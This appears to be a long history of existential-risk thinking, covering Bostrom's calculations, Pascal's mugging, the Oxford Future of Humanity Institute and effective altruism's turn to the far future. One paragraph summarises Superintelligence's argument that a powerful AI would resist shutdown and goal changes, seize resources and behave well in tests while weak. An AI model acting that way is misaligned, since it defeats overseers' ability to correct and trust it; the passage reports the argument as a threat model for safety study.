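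The number of people per star does not affect this result, because it multiplies the losses from delay and extinction equally. A reader who finds the simulated minds absurd can therefore still accept that safety matters more. The result does depend on the length of the future. If people discount future value by 1% a year, a year's delay loses about 1% of the total, so one percentage point of risk is worth only about one year of delay. Bostrom allowed that the loss from waiting would still be enormous with some discounting, but the ten-million-year comparison would not hold even at this modest rate.

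The calculation also assumes that a civilisation that escapes the present danger will survive for most of its billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad later corrected calculations of this kind to allow for risks that continue in later centuries. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom used the phrase in his title to mean the loss from settling space late, but authors now usually use it to mean the loss from never settling space at all.

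### Rees, Posner and Matheny

Several authors outside transhumanism were reaching similar conclusions. Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, who later co-founded a research centre in Cambridge, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. He thought our present civilisation had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to the end of the century. He worried most that biotechnology and other new techniques would give small groups, or even one careless laboratory worker, the power to kill millions.

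Rees's figure includes collapses of civilisation from which people might recover, so it is compatible with a much lower probability of extinction. Like Bostrom, he based his estimate on judgement. He also bet $1,000 that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties by 2020. Covid-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, but scientists still dispute whether it came from a laboratory, so the bet is hard to settle.

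In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, an American federal judge known for applying economics to law, worked out how much a government should spend on preventing a disaster by multiplying the disaster's cost by its probability. *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, published in *Resources*, summarises his rule as investing an amount equal to that product in prevention. Strictly, the product is the most it would be worth paying to remove the risk entirely, so a programme that halves the risk is worth at most half as much.

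Asteroids provide a simple example. Posner used $600 trillion as a deliberately low price for human extinction. Suppose that the chance of an impact large enough to kill everyone is one in a million per century, or about one in 100 million per year, as in the asteroid example given earlier. The most it would be worth spending is then

$600 trillion ÷ 100 million = $6 million a year.

The United States was spending about $4 million a year on detecting asteroids. On these numbers, the risk of extinction alone would not justify the large increase that Posner wanted. The case for an increase is much stronger if the calculation includes smaller impacts, which are far more common, or if a life is worth more than Posner's low price implied.

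Counting future generations makes the method almost unusable. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a calculation by the journalist Bryan Walsh, who valued every present and future life at $50,000. Extinction would then cost $150 quintillion, and it would make sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year, more than nine times world output, on preventing an asteroid strike. That sum implies that the annual chance of such a strike is about one in 200,000. If the chance were one in 100 million, the sum would fall to $1.5 trillion, still around 2% of world output for a single, very unlikely danger.

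Jason Matheny, who later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, avoided putting a price on humanity by working out the cost of each year of life saved. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, used the $20 billion defence system mentioned earlier, which would halve a one-in-a-million risk. He supposed that humanity would otherwise last about 1.6 million years with a population of ten billion, which gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. Removing half of the risk saves

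1.6 × 10¹⁶ × 0.0000005 = 8 billion life-years,

and $20 billion divided by 8 billion is $2.50 per life-year. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, welcomed this as a convincing return, and it is indeed far cheaper than most medical treatment.

Matheny's assumptions were cautious by Bostrom's standards: humanity would stay on Earth and last about as long as an earlier human species. His weakest number is probably the effect of the defence system, which was hypothetical. Researchers have continued to use his estimate as a starting point, and Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* builds directly on it. Asteroids suit such a calculation because scientists can estimate how often they strike. Engineered pandemics and superintelligence, which most of these authors considered more dangerous, have no comparable record.

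### A book and a conference survey

Bostrom and the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković tried to bring the separate specialists together in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Rees wrote the foreword, and 25 authors contributed 22 chapters on subjects including supervolcanoes, nuclear terrorism and totalitarian government. Posner wrote a chapter on cost-benefit analysis. Baum (2009), who reviewed the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, saw a new field emerging and pointed out that nobody can decide which danger is most pressing without studying several together.

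The editors defined a global catastrophe as any event that causes roughly ten million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. That threshold is far below extinction, and $10 trillion was about two months of world output in 2008. Yet the climate change chapter's conclusion, in Baum's summary, was that warming was unlikely to become a global catastrophic risk any time soon. This is hard to reconcile with the threshold, because a lasting loss of 1% of world output would add up to $10 trillion in less than 20 years. Baum also regretted that the book had no chapters on biodiversity loss or methods for collecting expert opinion.

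The Future of Humanity Institute had taken a rough survey of opinion that summer at a conference it held on the subject in Oxford. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the participants' guesses about disasters before 2100. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from all causes was 19%. The medians for some individual dangers were as follows.

| Danger before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
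|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The participants considered a natural pandemic six times as likely as superintelligent AI to kill a million people, but they considered AI a hundred times as likely to cause extinction. Their median estimate for AI was 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction, which suggests that they expected few survivors if AI ever killed on that scale.

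These figures are weak evidence about the real risks. The respondents were a small group who had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, and the survey report does not give their number. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero, and counting those as zeros would have lowered the medians. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Writers have often quoted the 19% figure since, usually because few other estimates were available.

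### The 10⁵⁴ life-years

Bostrom returned to the size of the stakes in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", published in *Global Policy* in 2013. He replaced the posthuman society of his 2002 paper with "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. He also gave his four classes plainer names: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. In the last, a civilisation reaches technological maturity with good prospects and then ruins them.

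One passage contains two multiplications that people have often cited. In the smaller one, a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ life-years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom then reduces existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

Bostrom correctly describes the result, 100 million lives, as at least a hundred times the value of a million lives.

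The larger multiplication starts with 10⁵⁴ years of life for simulated minds across the reachable universe. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right and reduces the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Step by step:

- 10⁵⁴ life-years ÷ 100 years per life = 10⁵² lives
- 10⁵² × 0.01 = 10⁵⁰ expected lives
- a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point = 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰
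- 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom wrote that the reduction is worth a hundred billion (10¹¹) times as much as a billion lives. His starting numbers give 10²¹ times as much, so the published figure is too small by a factor of ten billion.

The starting figure also looks doubtful. Bostrom equates the 10⁵⁴ life-years with 10⁷¹ computer operations, but in 2003 he had allowed 10¹⁷ operations for each second of a brain's activity. At that rate, 10⁷¹ operations would run a brain for 10⁵⁴ seconds, or about 3 × 10⁴⁶ years, which is about 30 million times less than he stated. If the number of operations is right and the number of years is a mistake, the same steps give about 3 × 10²² lives. That is still more than the 10²⁰ in the published comparison, so neither discrepancy would do much to weaken Bostrom's argument.

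It is more worrying that errors this large make no noticeable difference to an argument's conclusion. Nobody can tell whether an action lowers existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ or raises it by the same amount. Bostrom himself made the related point that the indirect effect on existential risk of saving a billion lives is almost certainly more important than the lives, and could be either positive or negative. Taken literally, the calculation would make nearly every action enormously valuable or enormously harmful, and nobody would know which. It can guide a decision only when there is good evidence that the action reduces the risk.

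### Pascal's mugging

Relying on very small probabilities of very large rewards raises a further objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, named it Pascal's mugging in a 2007 blog post. Bostrom (2009) turned it into a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger stops Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that the chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to reward Pascal for handing over his wallet. Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶, that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes.

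The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises him an extra 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in exchange. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will deliver at 10⁻¹⁶, which makes the expected reward 100 happy days. He has already said that he maximises expected value, that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, and that he is not risk-averse. He can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet. Almost everyone thinks he has been a fool, but the mugger has only applied Pascal's own principles.

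Pascal could have avoided the trap by finding larger promises harder to believe. He reasons this way earlier in the dialogue, when he says that the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't object. For this to work, Pascal's confidence must fall at least as fast as the promise grows, so that he puts the chance of receiving 10¹⁸ happy days below 10⁻¹⁸. That seems sensible when a stranger can name any number he likes.

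The argument that larger promises deserve more disbelief is less convincing when the large number comes from astronomy. Dylan Balfour makes this point in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. This mugger appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than to magic. The stars exist regardless of what he wants, so the size of his promise gives no special reason for disbelief.

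The objection damages some versions of the case for reducing existential risk more than others. If the chance of catastrophe this century is 19% and a large international effort could reduce it by one percentage point, the probabilities are no smaller than those behind many ordinary safety measures. Matheny's asteroid defence changes the risk by only one part in two million, but people insure themselves against dangers nearly as remote. Bostrom's larger calculation of 2013, however, multiplies a 1% chance that the estimate is right by a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰, which gives 10⁻²², a million times smaller than the chance that Pascal gave the mugger.

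Bostrom offered no solution in 2009. In a note to the 2013 paper, he acknowledged but set aside the unresolved problems that infinite values and extremely small chances pose for theories that add up value. One possible response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. This would rule out multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value, but any threshold is hard to justify, and the chance that one person's small contribution to a large project makes a difference may also fall below it.

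### Which of these arguments need the total view

Rees's even odds and the medians from the Oxford survey are estimates of what will happen, so they do not depend on any view about the value of extra lives. Posner's method doesn't either, if the price of extinction covers only people now alive. But the two multiplications of 2013 and the priority of safety over speed depend on the total view, or on another view under which preventing enormous numbers of good lives is an enormous loss.

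Bostrom calculated that, on a person-affecting view, sudden extinction would deprive six billion people of an average of about 40 years of life each, if none of them would live to benefit from the settlement of space. He compared this loss with poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that reducing existential risk would then be very important but would not take priority over everything else.

He then supposed that there was at least a 1% chance of a breakthrough that let some living people survive for billions of years. Preventing extinction would again matter enormously, because those people would have much to lose. But speed would matter too, since anyone who died of old age before the breakthrough would gain nothing from it. In the 2002 paper Bostrom had put the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, so a ten-year delay would mean about 550 million deaths, or 9% of a population of six billion.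 If the long lives are nearly all that counts, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least about nine percentage points. On the total view, a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point would justify the same delay. The two views can therefore support opposite policies on a dangerous technology that might also cure ageing.

Matheny's figure of $2.50 also relies on counting future people. Greaves and colleagues calculated that the same asteroid defence system costs about $5 million per life if only people now alive count. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that people would lose an average of 32.5 years of life each in a sudden extinction, so the system costs about $150,000 per year of life. That looks comparable to an expensive medical treatment, which a rich country might still buy.

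Matheny gave a second argument that avoids the total view. RealClearScience quotes his conclusion that spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence would be justified even if humanity were going to die out within a generation. With an extinction risk of only one in a million per century, that would mean valuing each life at roughly $250 million, many times the figure governments normally use. He was presumably also counting smaller impacts that would kill many people without ending humanity. If so, the argument supports asteroid defence in general but gives little support to preventing extinction in particular.

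Pascal's mugging does not depend on the dispute over the total view. The mugger promises the extra days to Pascal himself, who already exists, so Pascal would face the same argument for handing over his wallet even if he rejected that view. Bostrom's argument from a 1% chance of living for billions of years has a similar form, although 1% is a far larger probability than the mugger needed.

In 2013 Bostrom added reasons that do not depend on counting future lives. He cited the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought that we should care about humanity's future because it is a vast shared project to which we already belong. Bostrom also argued that because we may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, and later generations may understand it better, we should preserve their ability to find out and to act on what they learn. Extinction or a permanent dictatorship would end that ability. This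 gives people who disagree about the total view a common reason to avoid both, but it does not determine how much they should sacrifice to do so. Someone who expects later generations to choose badly also has less reason to keep their options open.

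## The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. He and his colleagues wrote on its first website that they hoped to make it "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". They initially had enough money to employ a few people for three years. The institute lasted until 2024 and had about 40 staff at its largest.

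### James Martin and the enhancement grants

The money came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who had written more than 100 books and believed that the twenty-first century would determine humanity's future. Ough's (2025) chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* repeats the staff's story that Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors. Bostrom remembers no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for the institute.

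Bostrom hired three researchers. One was Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist who belonged to the same online transhumanist group as Bostrom and stayed until the institute closed. Ough also counts Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, among Bostrom's first choices.

The institute's first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. The Oxford team studied ways of improving people's ability to think. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test comes from this period. If someone objects to raising human intelligence, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be an improvement. Someone who rejects both changes needs to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, they may just be favouring what already exists.

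In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the team did what the grant required while protecting some time for the questions they cared about most. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have served the grants more than the institute's purpose. One member complained at the time that the less relevant papers might put off private donors, even though the team had to write them because it lacked private money.

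### Finding a topic and handing it on

By 2010 the enhancement work was ending. The academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and the staff thought that catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence would matter much more in the coming years.

Sandberg calls this a typical change of direction and compares the institute to a greenhouse for seedlings. The researchers looked for an important but neglected topic and produced some early results to show that progress was possible. They then proposed a research agenda, attracted able people to it, and left the topic to them once it could survive elsewhere.

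Whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's working structure into software, went through most of these steps. The institute held a workshop on it in 2007, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a "roadmap" of the technologies it would need. Neuroscientists and microscope engineers elsewhere took up parts of the work, and many of the original participants returned to Oxford for a second workshop in 2023. The 2008 conference and *Global Catastrophic Risks* played a similar role in the study of catastrophic risk.

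The method was less orderly in practice than it sounds in retrospect, because the institute also had to pursue available funding. From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid it £0.9 million to study whether insurers that relied on the same catastrophe models might fail together. Sandberg thought the work was useful but not a natural fit for the institute, which later passed it to economists elsewhere in Oxford.

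### The main researchers

Bostrom's particular skill was to turn a vague worry into a concept that other people could use. In a paper on the "unilateralist's curse", he, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg considered cases in which any member of a group can act alone and the result affects everyone. Suppose that ten laboratories know how to make a dangerous virus and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

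1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Nobody in the example is malicious, and each laboratory is right 95% of the time. The paper proposed that each member give weight to the others' judgement or, better, that the group set up an institution to decide for everyone. Deferring to others works badly if the whole group makes the same mistake.

Sandberg worked on subjects ranging from brain emulation to the physical limits of what a civilisation could achieve, and often explained them to the press. With Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand, he showed why very small estimates of risk deserve suspicion. Suppose physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their argument is wrong, and a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster in that case, the possible error alone adds a risk of one in ten million, 100 times the physicists' figure. Sandberg,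 Ord and Hillerbrand found that earlier safety studies of accelerators had not dealt with this problem properly. However, nobody can calculate the one-in-10,000 figure, so their method can show that an estimate is unreliable but cannot provide a better one.

Ord wanted to quantify existential risks, and he helped to estimate an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards would drive humanity extinct. The estimate supported the view that most of the danger now comes from human activity. His book *The Precipice* brought this work to general readers in 2020.

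Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, joined in 2011. He used established physics and engineering to work out what a technology could do if someone built it. Bostrom hired Stuart Armstrong in about 2011 to work on the technical safety of AI. Armstrong studied how to keep a powerful system isolated and how to design one that would not resist interruption. With Bostrom and Carl Shulman, he also modelled a race between AI developers and found that competitors may sacrifice safety for speed if the winner takes everything.

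Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, worked with Ord to define existential catastrophe in terms of expected value. He also led the Research Scholars Programme from its launch in 2018. Applicants for jobs at the institute had often seemed too attached to narrow subjects, so the programme gave promising young researchers two years there to explore more widely.

### How one chapter became *Superintelligence*

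In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general. The chapter on AI kept growing as he found more problems to discuss, so he gave the subject its own book. He tested his ideas on a study group at the institute and circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a *New York Times* bestseller.

Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could take control of humanity's future. If it could improve its own design, it might pass from roughly human ability to something much greater before anyone could correct a mistake. Its intelligence would not make it kind, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Almost any goal would also give the machine reasons to keep itself running, to prevent people from changing the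 goal, and to acquire resources. In an example he first used in 2003, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. While still weak, such a machine would have a reason to behave well, so good behaviour in tests would not show that it was safe. Bostrom concludes that people need to know how to control a superintelligent machine before they build one.

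The argument applies most clearly to a single system with one overriding goal. Drexler objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that most tasks do not need such a system. Companies could get much of the benefit from many AI services, each designed for a limited job, which would be closer to normal engineering practice. Seth Baum, who had reviewed *Global Catastrophic Risks*, told Ough that AI seemed to be developing into many systems rather than one, although he thought it harsh to call the older forecast a mistake. Drexler's alternative is reassuring only if customers are content with limited services, because a company that wants a system to run a whole project unsupervised will still have a reason to pay for one that pursues goals.

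Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised the book. Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, wrote that it was "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. Warning people about a very powerful technology can also attract them to it. Ough suggests that Bostrom's vivid description may have made Altman and other chief executives more alert to the power of advanced AI, which Bostrom did not want, though nobody can test this.

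The effect on the institute's income is easier to see. Up to 2016 its main funders were the school Martin had founded at Oxford, Amlin and a few private donors, which together gave a little over £4 million. In 2015 its researchers won $1.8 million in the first round of grants from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with dangerous technologies. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, puts Musk's donation that year at £1 million. According to the Oxford Times, Musk's money was part of an international programme of grants for AI safety, so the two sums probably overlap. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to effective altruism, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in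 2018, the latter about three times what the main funders had given in the institute's first decade.

### What grew out of the institute

With this money the institute set up new teams, including one on biological risks. In early 2020 that team warned colleagues about the new coronavirus before Britain went into lockdown. Other researchers then built a pandemic forecasting site that reached 10,000 users a day.

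In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute lists existential risk, effective altruism, longtermism and AI governance among the ideas it helped to start. Such claims are easier to check for organisations and projects than for ideas. In the table, the information about AI Impacts comes from Ough and the rest from Sandberg.

| Organisation or area | Link to the institute |
|---|---|
| LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI | It grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that the institute helped to start in November 2006 |
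| Research on whole brain emulation | The 2007 workshop and the 2008 roadmap set out its first agenda |
| Oxford research on automation and jobs | Carl Frey and Michael Osborne made their estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk within a joint programme that began in 2011 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the institute's administrator, helped to set it up in 2012 and became its first executive director |
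| Global Priorities Project | The institute ran it with the Centre for Effective Altruism to advise on policy |
| AI Impacts, which collects expert forecasts | Katja Grace began the project with Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at the institute, and others |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Allan Dafoe started it as a programme at the institute in 2017, and it became independent in 2021 |
| Research on the moral status of AI | Robert Long led a programme on digital minds in the institute's last years |

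The Centre for the Governance of AI has the strongest link to the institute, because what had become the institute's largest team left together and continued the same work. It doesn't fit neatly as an example of handing on a mature topic, though, since Sandberg writes that the team left to escape the restrictions of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The Cambridge centre owes less to Bostrom's institute, because Martin Rees and others founded it and it took its own approach.

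The evidence of the institute's influence is weakest for people who did their important work after leaving. Ough mentions that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time there before they helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. The institute may have influenced both men, but their time there does not show that it did.

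### The freeze and the closure

Starting in 2020, the philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. By June 2022, staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 the university closed the institute.

Former staff blame bureaucracy. The faculty had limited capacity to process new appointments even before the freeze, and a large part of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent. An administrator at the institute invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led the pandemic forecasting, had an offer of funding to extend the forecasts worldwide and warn of a possible second wave. The university found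 the grant too difficult to accept, partly because he wanted to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine version of the same history, Ough reports that every former staff member he interviewed believed the faculty meant the restrictions to throttle the institute. They could describe what the restrictions did, but had no direct evidence of the motive. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, offered the less hostile explanation that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals that other philosophers cited, whereas the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By then the institute was also larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers.

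Some of the sharpest criticism of the management came from people who had helped to build the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used the wrong email system, travelled without risk assessments, and forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bills. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty without Cotton-Barratt's involvement, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year. The staff had also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, which they say annoyed the university further.

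The university has said little about the closure. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after such a review. The spokesperson acknowledged the institute's "important contribution" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Another spokesperson told Cherwell that the decision was difficult and thanked the research team. Bostrom told Ough that the university gave a lack of administrative capacity to manage the institute as its reason. In 2023 the university had suspended and then cleared him over a racist email he wrote in 1996. He asked whether the closure was related to the email, and the university said it was not.

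Ough had to rely mostly on the institute's account, because the university answered his detailed questions with its public statement and the head of the faculty declined an interview. His magazine also receives money from Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest funder. Even so, his evidence does not suggest that the faculty was simply hostile to research on the far future, since the same faculty housed the Global Priorities Institute, which studied related questions in a more conventional academic style and outlived Bostrom's institute.

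### Sandberg's own assessment

Sandberg had worked at the institute for eighteen years when he wrote the final report, and he warns that his account is biased and incomplete. He thinks the institute's greatest strength was its willingness to work on topics before they became fashionable and to stay with them for years, so he values long-term funding with few conditions more than large grants. He also credits the mix of disciplines, and administrators who understood the research and often joined in.

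He lists three failures. The staff put too little effort into university politics to form a stable relationship with the faculty, misjudged several times how other parts of Oxford would receive their messages, and kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as the institute grew. Bostrom relied on contracts of two or three years, which let him take chances on unusual people, but the institute offered an extension to only about 30% of them.

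All these failures are administrative, and Sandberg lists none in the research itself. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of the research was poor and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She objected to dividing existential risk into separate dangers such as AI and disease, and thought researchers should study the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. Factory farming, for instance, makes new pandemics more likely, while much of the field has concentrated on protective equipment for use once one has begun. The institute's staff usually replied that looking for such causes was reasonable but unlikely to bring a small research group quick results.

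## How effective altruism came to the far future, 2009 to 2019

Effective altruism began with people who wanted to help the very poor, but within about ten years most of longtermism's advocates came from it. Beard and Torres, whose history ends in 2020, had the impression, though they gave no count, that a large portion and maybe a significant majority of the scholars then studying existential risk were effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

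### Ord, MacAskill and the first organisations

Peter Singer had argued that we have as strong a duty to help someone 10,000 miles away as to help someone drowning in front of us. Inspired by Singer and Derek Parfit, Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, decided to give a significant part of his income to the charities that would most increase wellbeing. After many people asked him how they could do the same, he and William MacAskill, then a graduate student in philosophy, founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. In its early years the effective altruism movement mostly researched and raised money for ways of reducing global poverty, especially work against malaria and other tropical diseases.

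MacAskill, a Scot formerly called William Crouch, wrote his Oxford doctorate on how to act when we don't know which moral theory is right. In 2011 he and Benjamin Todd founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). The Centre for Effective Altruism was founded that year as a parent body for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. Beard and Torres report that people seriously considered calling the movement the "Effective Utilitarian Community". That name would have described many members accurately but put off anyone who wanted to give effectively without being a utilitarian.

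From the start, effective altruism had ties to researchers concerned about the far future. Ord had already worked with Nick Bostrom on the ethics of human enhancement when he started Giving What We Can, and most of the researchers who had studied existential risk before 2009 later embraced effective altruism.

### Malaria compared with extinction

Effective altruists compared causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable each problem was, where "tractable" refers to how much progress extra work would bring. Beard and Torres credit this framework to Open Philanthropy.

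Malaria does well on importance, because it kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and on tractability, because trials have shown that bed nets save lives. It is less neglected than many problems, because governments and large donors already spend heavily on it. Human extinction looks far more important than malaria if future people count, and far more neglected. Beard and Torres repeat Bostrom's finding that over three decades scholars published many more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. The comparison exaggerates the neglect, since people who work on nuclear weapons or epidemics may reduce the risk without writing about extinction. Extinction does worst on tractability, because no trial can show that a project has prevented it.

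A donor who wants strong evidence will therefore keep giving to malaria charities, while one who multiplies the three factors together will switch to reducing extinction risk if its importance is large enough to make up for the uncertainty. The same reasoning led many members to work on AI rather than nuclear war or climate change, because fewer people were working on it. They did not necessarily think AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

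Singer's argument about distance seemed to support the same conclusion, because if it doesn't matter how far away people are in space, it is hard to see why distance in time should matter. But the distant stranger in his argument already exists and will suffer without help. Extending the argument to the future gives us a reason to protect whoever will be alive then. It does not show that anything would be lost if nobody were alive, which Nick Beckstead, an American philosopher, tried to show.

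### Beckstead's main argument

Beckstead belonged to both the poverty and the far-future sides of the movement. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Muehlhauser (2013) introduced him as a former director of research at Giving What We Can who had also worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell. By then he was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had just joined the Future of Humanity Institute. In his Rutgers University doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) thanked Parfit, Bostrom and Ord for comments, and MacAskill for reading every chapter.

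His conclusion is that, from a global perspective, what matters most is to do what is best in expectation for the path our descendants follow over millions, billions and trillions of years. He meant this as a claim about good consequences, and he left open how much anyone must sacrifice for them. He also wrote that he did not have great confidence in it. The argument has four premises:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
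2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do would change the future's expected course by more than a ridiculously small amount. An improvement of one part in a million is enough.
4. If the future is that valuable and we can change it that much, then what matters most is to do what is best for its course.

To support the first premise, Beckstead argued that it would be overconfident to put the chance of surviving for a billion years below 1%. If humanity did last that long, it would probably have the technology to settle other solar systems, and some stars will burn for 100 trillion years. He gave at least a 1% chance to lasting that long too, provided that humanity had survived the first billion years. The expected length of the future is then at least

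0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years.

The second premise connects the length of the future to its value. Beckstead divided history into long periods, such as centuries, and made four assumptions. A period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one (Additionality). The amount a period adds does not depend on how well other periods go (Period Independence) or on when it occurs (Temporal Impartiality). The value of a gamble is its expected value (Risk Neutrality).

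He defended Period Independence with a story in which world leaders decide to build an asteroid defence to protect future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth came from a vast and happy civilisation in a region nobody can reach. It would be strange to cancel the defence on the grounds that the universe has already contained many good lives. For Temporal Impartiality he used Parfit's example of someone who buries broken glass in a wood. If we discount the future by 5% a year, a child's injury in 110 years is about 130 times less bad than the same injury in ten years, which is hard to believe.

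On these assumptions, a future of 10 billion expected years is worth 100 million times as much as the past century, if future centuries go about as well. Beckstead then compared two achievements. In one, a dramatic worldwide success makes the present century go twice as well, which is worth one extra century. In the other, humanity reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe by one in a million:

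10 billion years × 0.000001 = 10,000 years, or 100 centuries.

The small reduction in risk is worth 100 times as much. Beckstead thought humanity could achieve a reduction this size because it had already tracked most large asteroids, reduced its nuclear arsenals and set up systems to detect new diseases.

The hundredfold advantage comes almost entirely from the 100-trillion-year future, to which Beckstead gave one chance in 10,000. Without it, a 1% chance of a billion years is worth 10 million expected years, and a one-in-a-million reduction in risk saves ten of them, a tenth of the value of doubling the present century. For someone who puts a 1% chance on settling space and another 1% on lasting 100 trillion years afterwards, the same reduction saves about 100 years, which equals the value of doubling the century. Beckstead believed his percentages were too low, and a larger reduction in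 risk would restore the advantage even without space settlement. But at the figures he chose, the conclusion depends on a future that he said might seem better suited to science fiction.

### Trajectory changes, and targeted and broad efforts

Beckstead thought that maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, was too narrow. He asked readers to picture the future as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and culture over time. Economic progress usually moves the world along these curves faster, whereas a trajectory change alters their shape. Thomas Edison's invention of the light bulb had little effect on their shape, because someone else would soon have invented it. The United States Constitution is more like a trajectory change, because it could easily have been a different document and is now difficult to amend.

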